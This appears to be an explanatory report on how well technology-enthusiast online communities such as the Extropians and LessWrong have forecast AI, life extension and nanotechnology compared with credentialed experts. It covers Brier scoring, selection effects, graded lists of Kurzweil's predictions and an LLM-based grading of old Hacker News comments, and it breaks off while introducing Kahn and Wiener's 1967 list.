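# How Well Enthusiast Online Communities Have Forecast Technology, Compared with Credentialed Experts

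## Who is being compared and how a technology forecast is scored

Since the early 1990s, online groups of technology enthusiasts have published dates and odds for human-level AI (AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do), radical life extension and molecular nanotechnology (building machines and materials molecule by molecule). Over the same period, researchers in these and neighbouring fields have answered similar questions in surveys, panels and tournaments. Many of the dates have now passed, so one can start to compare the accuracy of the two groups.

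Suppose that in 1995 the members of a mailing list agreed that a certain invention would arrive in 2015, while a panel of professors said 2060. As of December 2026 the invention does not exist, so the list was wrong. But if the invention arrives in 2030, the list will still have been closer than the professors, missing by 15 years rather than 30.

### Enthusiasts, experts and generalists

An enthusiast community is a self-selected online group that follows a technology out of interest, whatever its members' qualifications. A credentialed expert is someone asked for a forecast because of their research record, degree or post in the field. Survey designers need a specific rule for who qualifies as an expert. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) invited people who had published peer-reviewed work in leading AI venues in the prior year, and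 2,778 of them answered in 2023. This rule selects people for their knowledge of the technology rather than their skill at prediction, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

The best-known generalist forecasters are superforecasters, who have a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments but usually no specialism in the field at hand. Most earned the title in a geopolitical tournament in the early 2010s. Others, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), qualified through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that also focuses mainly on geopolitics. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which introduced a 2022 tournament between superforecasters and experts, says superforecasters have been accurate "over short time horizons". It is still unclear whether that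 skill extends to forecasting inventions thirty years away.

These groups overlap. *A double feature on the Extropians* names Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler and Marvin Minsky as prominent members of the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list of enthusiasts for radical technology. Minsky was already a professor and a founder of AI as an academic field. Bostrom became an Oxford philosopher, and a question that credentialed experts answered in the 2022 tournament depends on whether he affirms, by 2030, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) exists.

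Experts can also be advocates. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, list herding and vested interest among the reasons to distrust expert opinion, and note that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health-technology forecasting, reports an analysis by Tichy of two Delphi surveys, in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. Respondents who rated their own knowledge highest tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat lower. Some of the apparent gap between amateurs and professionals may therefore reflect how devoted the forecasters are to a technology.

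### What makes a forecast scoreable

To be scored, a forecast needs a defined milestone, a date or a probability, and a resolution rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. If any of these is missing, the forecast is hard to prove wrong. A December 1996 mailing-list post headed *PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation* calls it a "good move" that an old drawing of a lunar colony, with a swimming pool and zoo, carries no year.

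A forecast can give a year and still be too vague to score reliably. A 1993 passage from *Wired* magazine, preserved in a database of old predictions at Elon University, predicted "remarkable results around 2015" from miniaturization, with device sizes shrinking to molecular dimensions. It also said that a million supercomputers could then fit in a pocket. A grader could mark the forecast right because transistors were tiny by 2015, or wrong because no pocket could hold that many supercomputers.

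The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a credentialed expert, published tables of dated forecasts on January 1, 2018. *Predictions Scorecard* defines even the vague-sounding entry "Not In My Lifetime" as not until after December 31, 2049, so anyone can check it.

Even a carefully worded question can be impossible to resolve. Grace and colleagues asked when various tasks would be "feasible" for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. This definition sensibly separates what is possible from what has been built, but if no laboratory tries, a grader has to guess whether one could have succeeded.

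### A worked example

The standard way to score probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), trying to settle an argument among meteorologists that had run for more than half a century. For yes-or-no questions, the score is now usually the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

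In this invented example, an enthusiast, a professor and a generalist each gave odds in January 2000 on whether four milestones would be reached by the end of 2010. The outcomes are also invented.

| Milestone by end of 2010 | Outcome | Enthusiast | Professor | Generalist | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery price halves | Yes | 90% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Drug doubles the lifespan of mice | No | 70% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
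| Laboratory builds a molecular gearbox | No | 60% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Program beats the champion at a board game | Yes | 80% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 50% happened | 75% | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| Brier score | | 0.225 | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.095 |

The enthusiast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on the battery question, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on the mouse question, 0.36 on the gearbox and 0.04 on the board game. These add up to 0.90, for an average of 0.225, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. The enthusiast was closest on both milestones that happened but lost that advantage on the two that did not.

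Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Here the enthusiast expected 75% of the milestones to arrive, the professor expected 30%, and half did. This comparison is crude, and a proper check would group forecasts by stated probability and measure whether, say, about 70% of the events rated 70% likely happened. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Answering 50% to all four questions would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped anyone tell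 which milestones would arrive.

The median column is an aggregate forecast, meaning one made by combining several. It beats all three people because it drops the enthusiast's 70% on the mice and the professor's 20% on the board game. This gain is common in real data but not guaranteed. If the champion had won the board game, the professor's middling score would have fallen to 0.045, the best in the group, while the median's would have risen to 0.145 and the enthusiast's to 0.375.

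The number of questions matters a great deal. Bryce Space and Technology's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts* aimed to check at least 400 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), which tests statistical models of technical advance, uses 2,393 predictions per model, yet some of its probability bands contain fewer than 20 cases. Most enthusiasts and most professors have made at most a handful of forecasts with dates attached.

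### Dates, and forecasts that are still open

Many older forecasts give a year but no probability. The natural measure for these is timing error, the actual year minus the forecast year, which is positive if the forecast was too early. A forecast is called optimistic here if it gives an earlier date or a higher chance of progress than events justify, whether or not the invention would be good for anyone.

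A forecast that gives only a year can mean several things. If it means the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of the technology arriving, it is about as likely to be too early as too late, as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* points out. A single missed date is therefore weak evidence against the forecaster, but a long run of misses in the same direction is much stronger evidence.

Forecasts are harder to score when the event has not happened. The mailing list's "2015" is already at least eleven years off, and the error grows each year the invention does not arrive. The professors' "2060" has no measurable error yet, and will have none until the invention arrives before that date or 2060 passes without it.

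Suppose seven people forecast that an invention will arrive in 2010, 2020, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, and it will actually arrive in 2040. The group is unbiased, because its errors average zero. But a grader in December 2026 can mark only the 2010 and 2020 forecasts, which are both too early. The grader would be correct to report that every forecast whose date has passed was too optimistic, but that report would badly mislead readers about the group as a whole.

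Grading only the milestones that have already happened can create the opposite distortion. It favors milestones that came quickly, which makes cautious forecasters look too pessimistic. A fair record must include open questions as well as closed ones, even if the only possible grade for an open question is "at least eleven years late" or "too soon to tell".

It also helps to score feasibility and timing separately. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, reports an impression from reading that futurists have been far more accurate than "elite common sense" about what would prove feasible but often too optimistic about when. A commenter warns that picking past predictions unsystematically may turn up the ones that were right or the ones that were spectacularly wrong. Still, a community could plausibly be good at judging feasibility and poor at judging timing,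 and a single score would hide that difference.

### How comparisons go wrong

The most basic problem in comparing groups is that they have usually answered different questions. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For every *occupation*, they gave the same chance by 2116. Even on the task question alone, respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. If an enthusiast forum had answered the task question and a university faculty the occupation question, they could have appeared to disagree by 69 years while believing much the same thing.

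Conditional forecasts are similarly hard to score. "Within ten years, given a billion dollars a year" is a valid forecast, but it is neither right nor wrong if nobody provides the money. People who repeat it tend to drop the condition, and the forecaster is then either blamed for the lack of funding or able to use it to excuse any failure.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil is often credited with 86% accuracy, based on a count of 147 predictions, with 115 judged correct and 12 "essentially correct". The software engineer and blogger Dan Luu graded an archived copy of the list cited for that claim and got 7%. A gap that large reflects differences in grading more than Kurzweil's accuracy. People remember successes, and someone who already knows what happened can read a vague sentence generously or harshly. Luu had a related problem in choosing whom to grade. The futurists in the study came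 from a Wikipedia list and all did poorly, so Luu added predictors with decent records from memory, and acknowledges that this may bias the comparison.

Using a panel of graders does not remove the difficulty. When a panel assessed a 1967 list of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, Open Philanthropy notes, its members differed greatly on how many had come true. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* compares the panel's overall verdict, a success rate above 40%, with a rate of 10% for breakthroughs predicted by the magazine *MIT Technology Review*. But the 10% counts only technologies with more than $10 billion in sales. Many working inventions never sell that much, so part of the difference comes from using different standards for success. The best protection is to set the scoring rules before the outcome is known and to hide from graders who made each forecast.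 It is too late to set rules in advance for forecasts from the 1990s, but the forecasters' names can still be hidden.

Selection effects are subtler, and arise because the people who join a field or forum, or who speak in public, differ from those who don't. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, gives an example in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. Ten hypothetical authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have reason to mention it, so someone who later collects their predictions finds only early dates. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, where people answer whether or not they have something exciting to say, and very roughly estimated the effect at less than a decade.

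Self-selection into a field may have a larger effect, because people who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it. Among statements made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median predicted dates of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes from such gaps that insiders' predictions are probably decades too early.

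That conclusion deserves less weight now than when AI Impacts drew it. The sample included only six futurists and six "others", and AI Impacts concedes that the insiders may have known more. The wider field has since moved toward the insiders' view. Grace and colleagues' median date for machines outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Selection means that a group's average is not a neutral sample of informed opinion, but it doesn't show that the group is wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests surveying a broader population as a partial remedy. This reduces the selection but may also bring in people who know less.

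### What a forecaster has to beat

Beating the other group shows little skill if both groups do worse than a rule anyone could apply in a minute. Two such rules serve as baselines. The "no change" rule is to predict that next year will look like this year. Trend extrapolation is to predict that change will continue at the same rate.

Which baseline is harder to beat depends on the technology. Farmer and Lafond note that coal, after inflation, cost about the same in the early 2010s as in 1890, so "no change" would have been a good forecast. The price of solar modules, however, had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. The simplest form of their method takes the logarithm of today's cost and adds its average yearly change once for each year ahead. For a solar module at $0.82 per watt in 2013, ten more years at 10% gives 0.82 × 0.9¹⁰, or about $0.29. Farmer and Lafond tested the method on past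 data for 53 technologies, using only the data from before each forecast. This let them estimate how large its errors typically are and how they grow as the forecast reaches further ahead, which is known for hardly any human forecaster.

Predicting "no change" and extending the past trend are surprisingly strong baselines. In the 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions have resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either baseline. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough for a weak advantage over "no change" but none over the trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. "No change" is nearly always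 right on such questions, though it would have done terribly on a sudden breakthrough.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) found that statistical models predicted 2019 energy technology costs more accurately than experts did. Both underestimated progress for almost every technology, so technology forecasts do not always err toward optimism. Even a tested method can still give a wide range. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) extrapolate the S-shaped curves along which technologies spread, and their 90% range for the world's solar electricity in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year.

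All these baselines need a series of past measurements, which exists for solar power but not for a molecular assembler or a cure for ageing. To extrapolate toward either of those, a forecaster must first decide what to measure and what level would count as achieving it. That choice alone can put two forecasts based on the same data decades apart.

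## What archived forums and mailing lists show

Much of the early evidence on enthusiasts' forecasts comes from what they wrote to one another, including a great deal from the Extropians, whose mailing list had Hanson, Drexler and Minsky among its members. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, described the Extropians as a loose association of computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. They hoped to live indefinitely, settle space and, in some cases, upload their minds into computers. Many came to the group through cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

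Their organizer, Max More, ran the Extropy Institute from an upstairs room in a Los Angeles apartment. About 360 people paid for membership and another 500 followed the mailing list. The group's magazine, *Extropy*, reached several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed*. More told McClellan that everything in the magazine had to seem "within the bounds of scientific possibility", which is a standard for feasibility but not for timing. McClellan found the group faintly absurd, but said that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

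The extropians mailing list survives almost as its members wrote it. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post introducing a tool for browsing it, counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Adding a successor list brings the total to 256,000 messages over 20 years, with a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives. Most links in the old messages no longer work, so messages that did little more than share a link are now hard to judge.

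### Seven forecasts from 1995

In 1995 seven Extropians put dates on some of the movement's largest hopes. According to Maxwell Tabarrok's *A double feature on the Extropians* (2023), they gave best estimates for indefinite biological lifespans and for "reproducing asteroid eaters", machines that would mine asteroids and build copies of themselves from the material. The forecasts almost certainly come from "Future Forecasts", a feature in issue 15 of the magazine. Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index, credits it to Drexler, More, the digital-money theorist Nick Szabo, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonics executive Stephen Bridge, the computer scientist Mark Miller and the futurist FM-2030. (FM-2030 took that name in the hope of celebrating a hundredth birthday in 2030, and died in 2000.)

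Neither indefinite lifespans nor self-copying asteroid miners exist in December 2026, so any of the seven who predicted either one for a year before 2026 was wrong. Drexler's answers seem to have been the furthest off. By later accounts, he expected complete molecular assemblers (machines that build objects molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves), the revival of cryonics patients, and uploaded minds by 2026, and none of these has arrived.

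How serious this error is depends on whether and when all three arrive. If they arrive in the late 2050s, the wait will have been about twice as long as Drexler expected, and an admirer could reasonably say that Drexler foresaw what was coming but misjudged the timing. If they never arrive, Drexler was wrong about something more basic than timing.

Seven people chosen by a magazine are a poor sample of the membership, and several had careers or reputations that depended on the technologies in question. The known milestones were also all radical ones that have not happened, so none of the seven can yet have been too cautious. Adding some nearer milestones, such as free video calls or a computer beating the world chess champion, could have shown whether they were sometimes too cautious.

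Tabarrok also read through the forum and was "constantly surprised" by how much of today's discussion of AI and existential risk its members had already covered in 1996. So the Extropians raised some important questions early, even though their predicted dates look poor.

### Members who checked their own record

Some members wanted to know how well the list was doing at forecasting. In May 1998 Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the Extropy Institute, asked others for specific, checkable predictions covering the 20 years from 2000, in five-year steps (Burch 1998, *Near-Term Scenarios*). The outline had 15 headings, from genetics to art, under each of five dates. Burch withheld any personal forecasts at first, which was sensible because people tend to drift toward the first number they see.

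Nine days later, in *Re: Near-Term Scenarios*, Burch reviewed the replies and posted a scenario for 2005 to 2015. He predicted that by 2015 effective genetic therapies would exist for most diseases, and software agents would be important economic actors, treated the same as human agents in law and business. A small human base on the Moon would manage prospecting, and virtual meetings would have replaced a large share of business travel. He expected assemblers to come after 2015, "although how much later I don't think we can say", because controlling them seemed to need enormous advances in computing.

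Burch also noticed that members who worked with computers were more optimistic than others about computer speed, but less optimistic about medicine and space than people who followed those fields closely. Burch took this as a sign that the people who followed a field closely knew more about it. For instance, few outsiders had heard how many private rocket ventures were under way, and these seemed "very likely" to bring impressive advances in Earth orbit and beyond before 2010.

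By March 2001 another member, Randy Smith, had asked for volunteers to help collect the list's failed predictions. Smith had tried to compile them but found the archive's search function too slow. Burch (2001), in *Re: Volunteers search extropian archives for bad predictions?*, replied with a self-assessment of predictions for 2000 to 2015, apparently the ones from the 1998 thread. Burch rated the space predictions worst, "being characteristically over-optimistic", the computing ones a little too conservative, and the medical and biotechnology ones "spot-on".

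Burch followed space closely and was more hopeful about it than the computer specialists were, but he did worst on it. The professionals in Tichy's Delphi surveys showed a similar tendency. Following a field closely seems to raise people's hopes for it, whether or not it makes their predicted dates more accurate.

But Burch graded the forecasts in 2001, when the fifteen-year period had barely begun, and could judge only whether things were heading in the right direction. The later part of the medical forecast turned out badly. By the end of 2015, European regulators had approved one gene therapy for an inherited disease and American regulators had approved none, far short of the forecast's claim about most diseases. The computing forecasts no longer look too conservative, since in 2015 virtual reality was still a niche product and software agents had nothing like the legal standing of human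 ones. Burch did better on some social trends. Fertility in the United States fell after 2007, and energy use in rich countries levelled off, though not because people had replaced real Lamborghinis with virtual ones, as the scenario supposed.

### Other dates from the list

In *Re: Futurism not so hard after all?*, the Australian science fiction writer Damien Broderick (1999) shared with the list a newspaper article about life in 2050. The article said that artificial intelligence "will be achieved by around 2025", after which most people would not work because AIs would "toil for nothing". It also said that assemblers should be available by 2050 or earlier, and that by then medicine "might have put an end to routine ageing". It predicted a complete human genome sequence within the first few years of the 21st century, and the Human Genome Project delivered a nearly complete one in 2003.

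The table compares the main dated forecasts from both members with the position in December 2026. These forecasts were selected because they give years for AI, ageing, nanotechnology or space, and were not drawn at random from 130,000 messages. Posts with dates are easier to find than posts in which members declined to give any, so this selection overstates how readily members named a year.

| Forecast | Made by | Date given | Position in December 2026 | Timing error |
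|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy for most diseases | Burch, 1998 | By 2015 | Not met | At least 11 years |
| Software agents with the legal standing of human agents | Burch, 1998 | By 2015 | Not met | At least 11 years |
| Small human base on the Moon | Burch, 1998 | By 2015 | Not met | At least 11 years |
| Full molecular assemblers | Burch, 1998 | After 2015 | Open | None possible yet |
| AI "achieved" | Broderick, 1999 | Around 2025 | Depends on the definition | Unclear |
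| Molecular assemblers | Broderick, 1999 | By 2050 | Open | None possible yet |
| End of routine ageing (a possibility) | Broderick, 1999 | By 2050 | Open | None possible yet |

The AI forecast is hard to grade because Broderick gave no test that would settle whether it came true. By 2025 AI programs were writing software and passing professional examinations, which a reader in 1999 might well have accepted as artificial intelligence. But most working-age adults still had jobs, and the programs cost money to use. A grader in 2015 would probably have called the date wildly optimistic, though today it looks respectable. The forecast about assemblers has not become more plausible in the same way. A community's record can therefore look quite different depending on which technology the grader picks, and in which year.

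Members knew that projecting trends forward was risky. In *PREDICTION*, a 1996 thread on naive extrapolation, Gregory Sullivan pointed out that Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, originally had a doubling time of 12 months, while people by then quoted 18. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months multiplies the count by about 1,000, compared with about 100 for doubling every 18 months.

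### Why the boldest forecasts travel furthest

Outsiders mostly met the Extropians through the press, and Robin Hanson thought the press gave a distorted picture of futurists in general. In September 1998 More complained to the list about a newspaper article on life extension. More had told the reporter that nobody could time the necessary breakthroughs, and the article gave the impression that futurists simply didn't care about timing. (Three years earlier More had been among the contributors to "Future Forecasts", so this may have been a change of mind.)

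In *The Problem with Futurism*, Hanson (1998) attributed the misquotation to incentives. People who want media attention make extreme claims because those get coverage. Academics want to show how much they know, so they claim only what they can support with specific evidence, and more of that evidence points to a future like the present than to a strange one. Others notice that the academic estimates are too tame and try to "balance" them with even more extreme claims. Experienced readers come to expect visionaries to overestimate change and academics to underestimate it, and they interpret everyone's claims accordingly. Moderate futurists get no coverage, and academics who write careful papers about large future changes have them rejected, which Hanson reported experiencing.

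If this is right, the two groups should miss in opposite directions. The energy experts whom Meng and colleagues studied did underestimate progress, as the argument predicts for academics. But Hanson offered no data, and the argument is about public statements, whereas list members were writing for each other. Broderick's article also fits the argument poorly. Broderick told the list that the newspaper version "deliberately avoided Singularities" and other ideas that might repel ordinary readers. Broderick was milder in public than among friends, so a wider audience can make forecasts either bolder or more cautious.

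Hanson's remedy was a place where people gain a reputation for accuracy. One candidate was "idea futures", markets in which people bet on factual questions, which survived in play-money form as the Foresight Exchange. In a July 1998 message quoted in *Re: The Singularity* (Leitl, 1998), Hanson argued that forecasters do not need to rule anything out to improve, only to assign a higher probability to what turns out to be the right answer. Leitl replied by asking, with some irony, for the algorithm that produces such numbers. Neither Burch's scenario from two months earlier nor Broderick's article from the following year contains any probabilities.

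### Grading an old forum with a language model

Smith's plan to collect failed predictions stalled because it took too much work, but that obstacle has largely gone. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, graded a month of old discussions from Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. He got the idea from reading the site's front page from exactly ten years before and mentally grading the comments (Karpathy, 2025, *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*).

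Karpathy then had an AI coding model write the software, which took about three hours. The program downloaded the 30 front-page articles for each day of December 2015, along with all the comments, and sent each of the 930 discussions to the language model GPT-5.1. According to the project's website, *HN Time Capsule* (2025), the model could browse the web. Its instructions were to summarize the discussion, research what had happened since, pick the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, give individual commenters letter grades, and score from 0 to 10 how interesting the discussion was in retrospect. The program then collected the grades by account and ranked the accounts. The whole run took about an hour and cost $58, roughly six cents a discussion. At that price, grading all 130,000 Extropian messages individually would cost about $8,000.

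Two comments from December 23, 2015 illustrate the grades on *Hall of Fame*, the project's ranking page. One commenter, writing two days after SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket, predicted that SES, a satellite operator, would be the first big customer for a reused booster. The commenter received an A+, and SES did launch a satellite on one in 2017. In another discussion, a commenter strongly recommended HPKP, a system that let websites tell browsers which encryption keys to trust. Browser makers later abandoned it because it was dangerous in practice. This commenter still received a B, because the same grade also covered a correct forecast about the importance of a different security system.

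Many grades have nothing to do with forecasting. On *Hall of Fame*, one commenter has an A for an accurate account of American bombing tactics in the Second World War, another has a B+ for recommending a novel about Alzheimer's disease, and a third has a C for submitting an article without a visible prediction. Commenters earn good grades for being right and well informed, which probably goes along with foresight but isn't the same.

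Some of the best grades went to people who expected little to change. One commenter received an A+ partly for saying that AES, a standard encryption method, would remain safe for decades. The model's grade described this as "borne out so far", but only one decade had passed, so the forecast could not yet be fully assessed. Another commenter received an A+ for expecting the standard for the programming language Haskell to stay conservative. These may have been good forecasts, but the project never compared anyone's forecasts with a baseline that predicts no change.

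The ranking is fragile. The first two accounts have 25 and 41 grades, but the next four have between three and five each. Karpathy used a scoring method like that of the film site IMDb, which pulls the scores of accounts with few grades toward the average. The published scores fit a rule that counts an A+ as 4.3, an A as 4.0 and an A− as 3.7, then adds three imaginary grades of about 3.07 to each account's record. The sixth-ranked account has two A+ grades and an A, which gives (4.3 + 4.3 + 4.0 + 9.2) ÷ 6, or 3.63. If the model had given a B (3.0) in place of one A+, the score would have been 3.42. The accounts in third to seventeenth place all score between 3.65 and 3.58, so that one change would have dropped the account below seventeenth place. The same change to the first-ranked account's grades would have left it in first place.

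The 3.07 also suggests that the typical grade was about a B. This is rather generous for a test of foresight.

The model also had access to the outcomes while it identified predictions, interpreted them and graded them, all in one pass. The same weakness let graders of Kurzweil's predictions reach such different totals. Its input also included usernames, some of them well known, which may have influenced the grades. Karpathy thought the model's analysis was better and more detailed than a person's casual reading, but he did not report comparing its grades with those of independent human graders or grading the same discussion twice to see whether the results changed.

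Most of these problems would be easy to fix, though it would be unfair to hold an afternoon's project to the standard of a forecasting study. One model could extract the predictions, with names removed, and write down what would count as success before another model looked up what happened. Grading each discussion several times would show how consistent the grades are. Karpathy put the intermediate data online, so others could try this.

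Grading more comments would not allow a comparison with credentialed experts, because nobody asked them the same questions in December 2015. The commenters also include experts. The sixth-ranked account that Karpathy names belongs to Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, and two of its three grades are for criticism of Telegram, a rival app. A high score for that account is some evidence of the value of professional knowledge, but very little evidence that enthusiasts can or cannot match it.

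### Silent readers and missing odds

Archives are more reliable than memory because they preserve what people wrote before they knew the outcome. In the comments under MinibearRex's *Disappointment in the Future* (2012), a LessWrong post, one reader complained of waiting for Drexler's nanotechnology since before many others on the site were born. Another said that a surprising number of predictions that had failed for 2009 were coming true in 2012. Each had a real pattern in mind and could have built a persuasive history of futurism from it, but other people can at least check such a history against the old messages.

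But an archive records only those who wrote. About 500 people were following the Extropian list in 1995, and we don't know what the silent ones believed. The publication bias that AI Impacts described probably applies here too, and members who thought assemblers were a century away may have stopped reading. Even the active members did not share one outlook, so the archive does not justify quoting any one of them as "the Extropian view". Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes former participants still arguing over AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once wrote hopefully on the list about self-improving machines, now regards advanced AI as a major threat to human existence, while others stress the danger of failing to build it.

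The posts also leave out the forecaster's confidence, which is needed to calculate a Brier score. Broderick's post predicting AI by around 2025 survives intact but gives no probability, which might have been 90% or 40%. If a grader decides that AI did not arrive, the Brier score is 0.81 for a 90% forecast and 0.16 for a 40% forecast. If the grader decides that it did, the scores are 0.01 and 0.36.

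## Published lists of predictions graded years later

Anyone who grades old forum posts has to guess which remarks the writers meant as forecasts. Published lists of predictions with dates largely avoid this problem, and several people have graded whole lists.

Ray Kurzweil is the forecaster whom enthusiasts follow most. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and beyond. He also developed commercial speech-recognition systems, so he was a professional on some of these questions. He graded his own predictions twice in 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that in January he counted 89 of the book's 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct. He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a score of 94%. By October, he had graded a longer list in *How My Predictions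 Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) and reached the familiar 86%, judging 17 of the rest partly correct and 3 wrong.

### What volunteers made of Kurzweil's list

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited graders on LessWrong and Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine did the grading. Each received the statements in a different random order, so even those who stopped early had graded a fair sample. They graded between 10 and 172 statements each, for a total of 531 grades on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false.

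Under the instructions, graders could count a prediction as correct if it came true as late as 2011. They had to interpret words like "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, and they could not give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt. They also had to ignore how obvious a prediction was, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as fully correct.

The volunteers marked 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, marked 30% true and 57% false. Its members chose which statements to grade, and Armstrong had left out the instruction to judge each statement separately, so some may have marked down a correct detail because the main claim beside it had failed. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

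Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (Armstrong, 2020) collected 3,078 grades from 34 volunteers on 105 statements. The volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 50% false, and could not decide on 10%. Predictions about virtual reality did particularly badly. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false.

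Some of the fall from 42% to 24% may come from a difference in the grading rules. Kurzweil's ten-year predictions had two extra years to come true, but *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required his twenty-year predictions to be true in 2019 itself. A proportional extension would have given them until 2023. A few more predictions about software might then have counted as correct, though probably not enough to close the gap.

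### How one prediction can score 0%, 50% or 100%

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. On an intelligent road, a car would lock on to sensors in the highway and the driver could relax. He was right about local roads, but no country had a working network of intelligent roads in 2009 or in 2011.

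A grader who treats Kurzweil's prediction about roads as a single prediction, and requires every part to be right, gives him 0 out of 1. Armstrong listed it as two statements, and one volunteer reported marking the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true, which gives 1 out of 2. A very generous grader could count a test track as enough for full marks, because "in use" doesn't specify how many roads or drivers.

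Kurzweil has defended other predictions in much the same way. He said his forecast of displays built into eyeglasses was right because some existed and he had never said they would be common. But he had predicted that telephone translation would be "commonly used", and he defended that forecast by pointing to phone apps that appeared at the end of 2009. IEEE Spectrum also reports that he claimed many or most chips being made were three-dimensional, although a 2008 market study projected that such chips would reach only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015.

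A grader's strictness can also change the score of a whole list. *Disappointment in the Future*, in its original December 2008 version, reproduced 31 of the predictions for 2009. One commenter counted 9 as correct (29%) on a generous reading and 2 (6%) on a strict one. The strict figure is close to Dan Luu's 7%. Luu graded a different list, but strictness alone could plausibly explain most of the gap between Luu's score and that of Armstrong's volunteers.

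Another commenter scored the purely technical predictions separately from those that depended on what people would buy and use. By this count, Kurzweil was right on 6 of 7 technical predictions but earned only 5 of 24 points on the others. These are one reader's tallies and include many half points, but they fit the predictions on the list, such as that people would dictate most of their text and wear a dozen networked computers. Speech recognition worked reasonably well by 2009, but most people preferred to type.

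Luu criticized Kurzweil's method, arguing that he looks for exponential growth and rounds up the evidence until he finds it. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu put the actual annual rise at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide rise due to poorer countries catching up.

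Other futurists scored poorly in Luu's grading despite having scientific careers. The physicist Michio Kaku, who boasted of interviewing more than 150 scientists, scored 3%. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50% on predictions that drew on his knowledge of his own industry. Luu took this as evidence that detailed knowledge of a field helps. That may be right, but Yegge was one of the predictors Luu had picked from memory.

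### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn was a nuclear strategist who turned to forecasting in the 1960s and made it a business. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. They could draw on five years of work by their research institute, so the list is a fair example of professional futurism.

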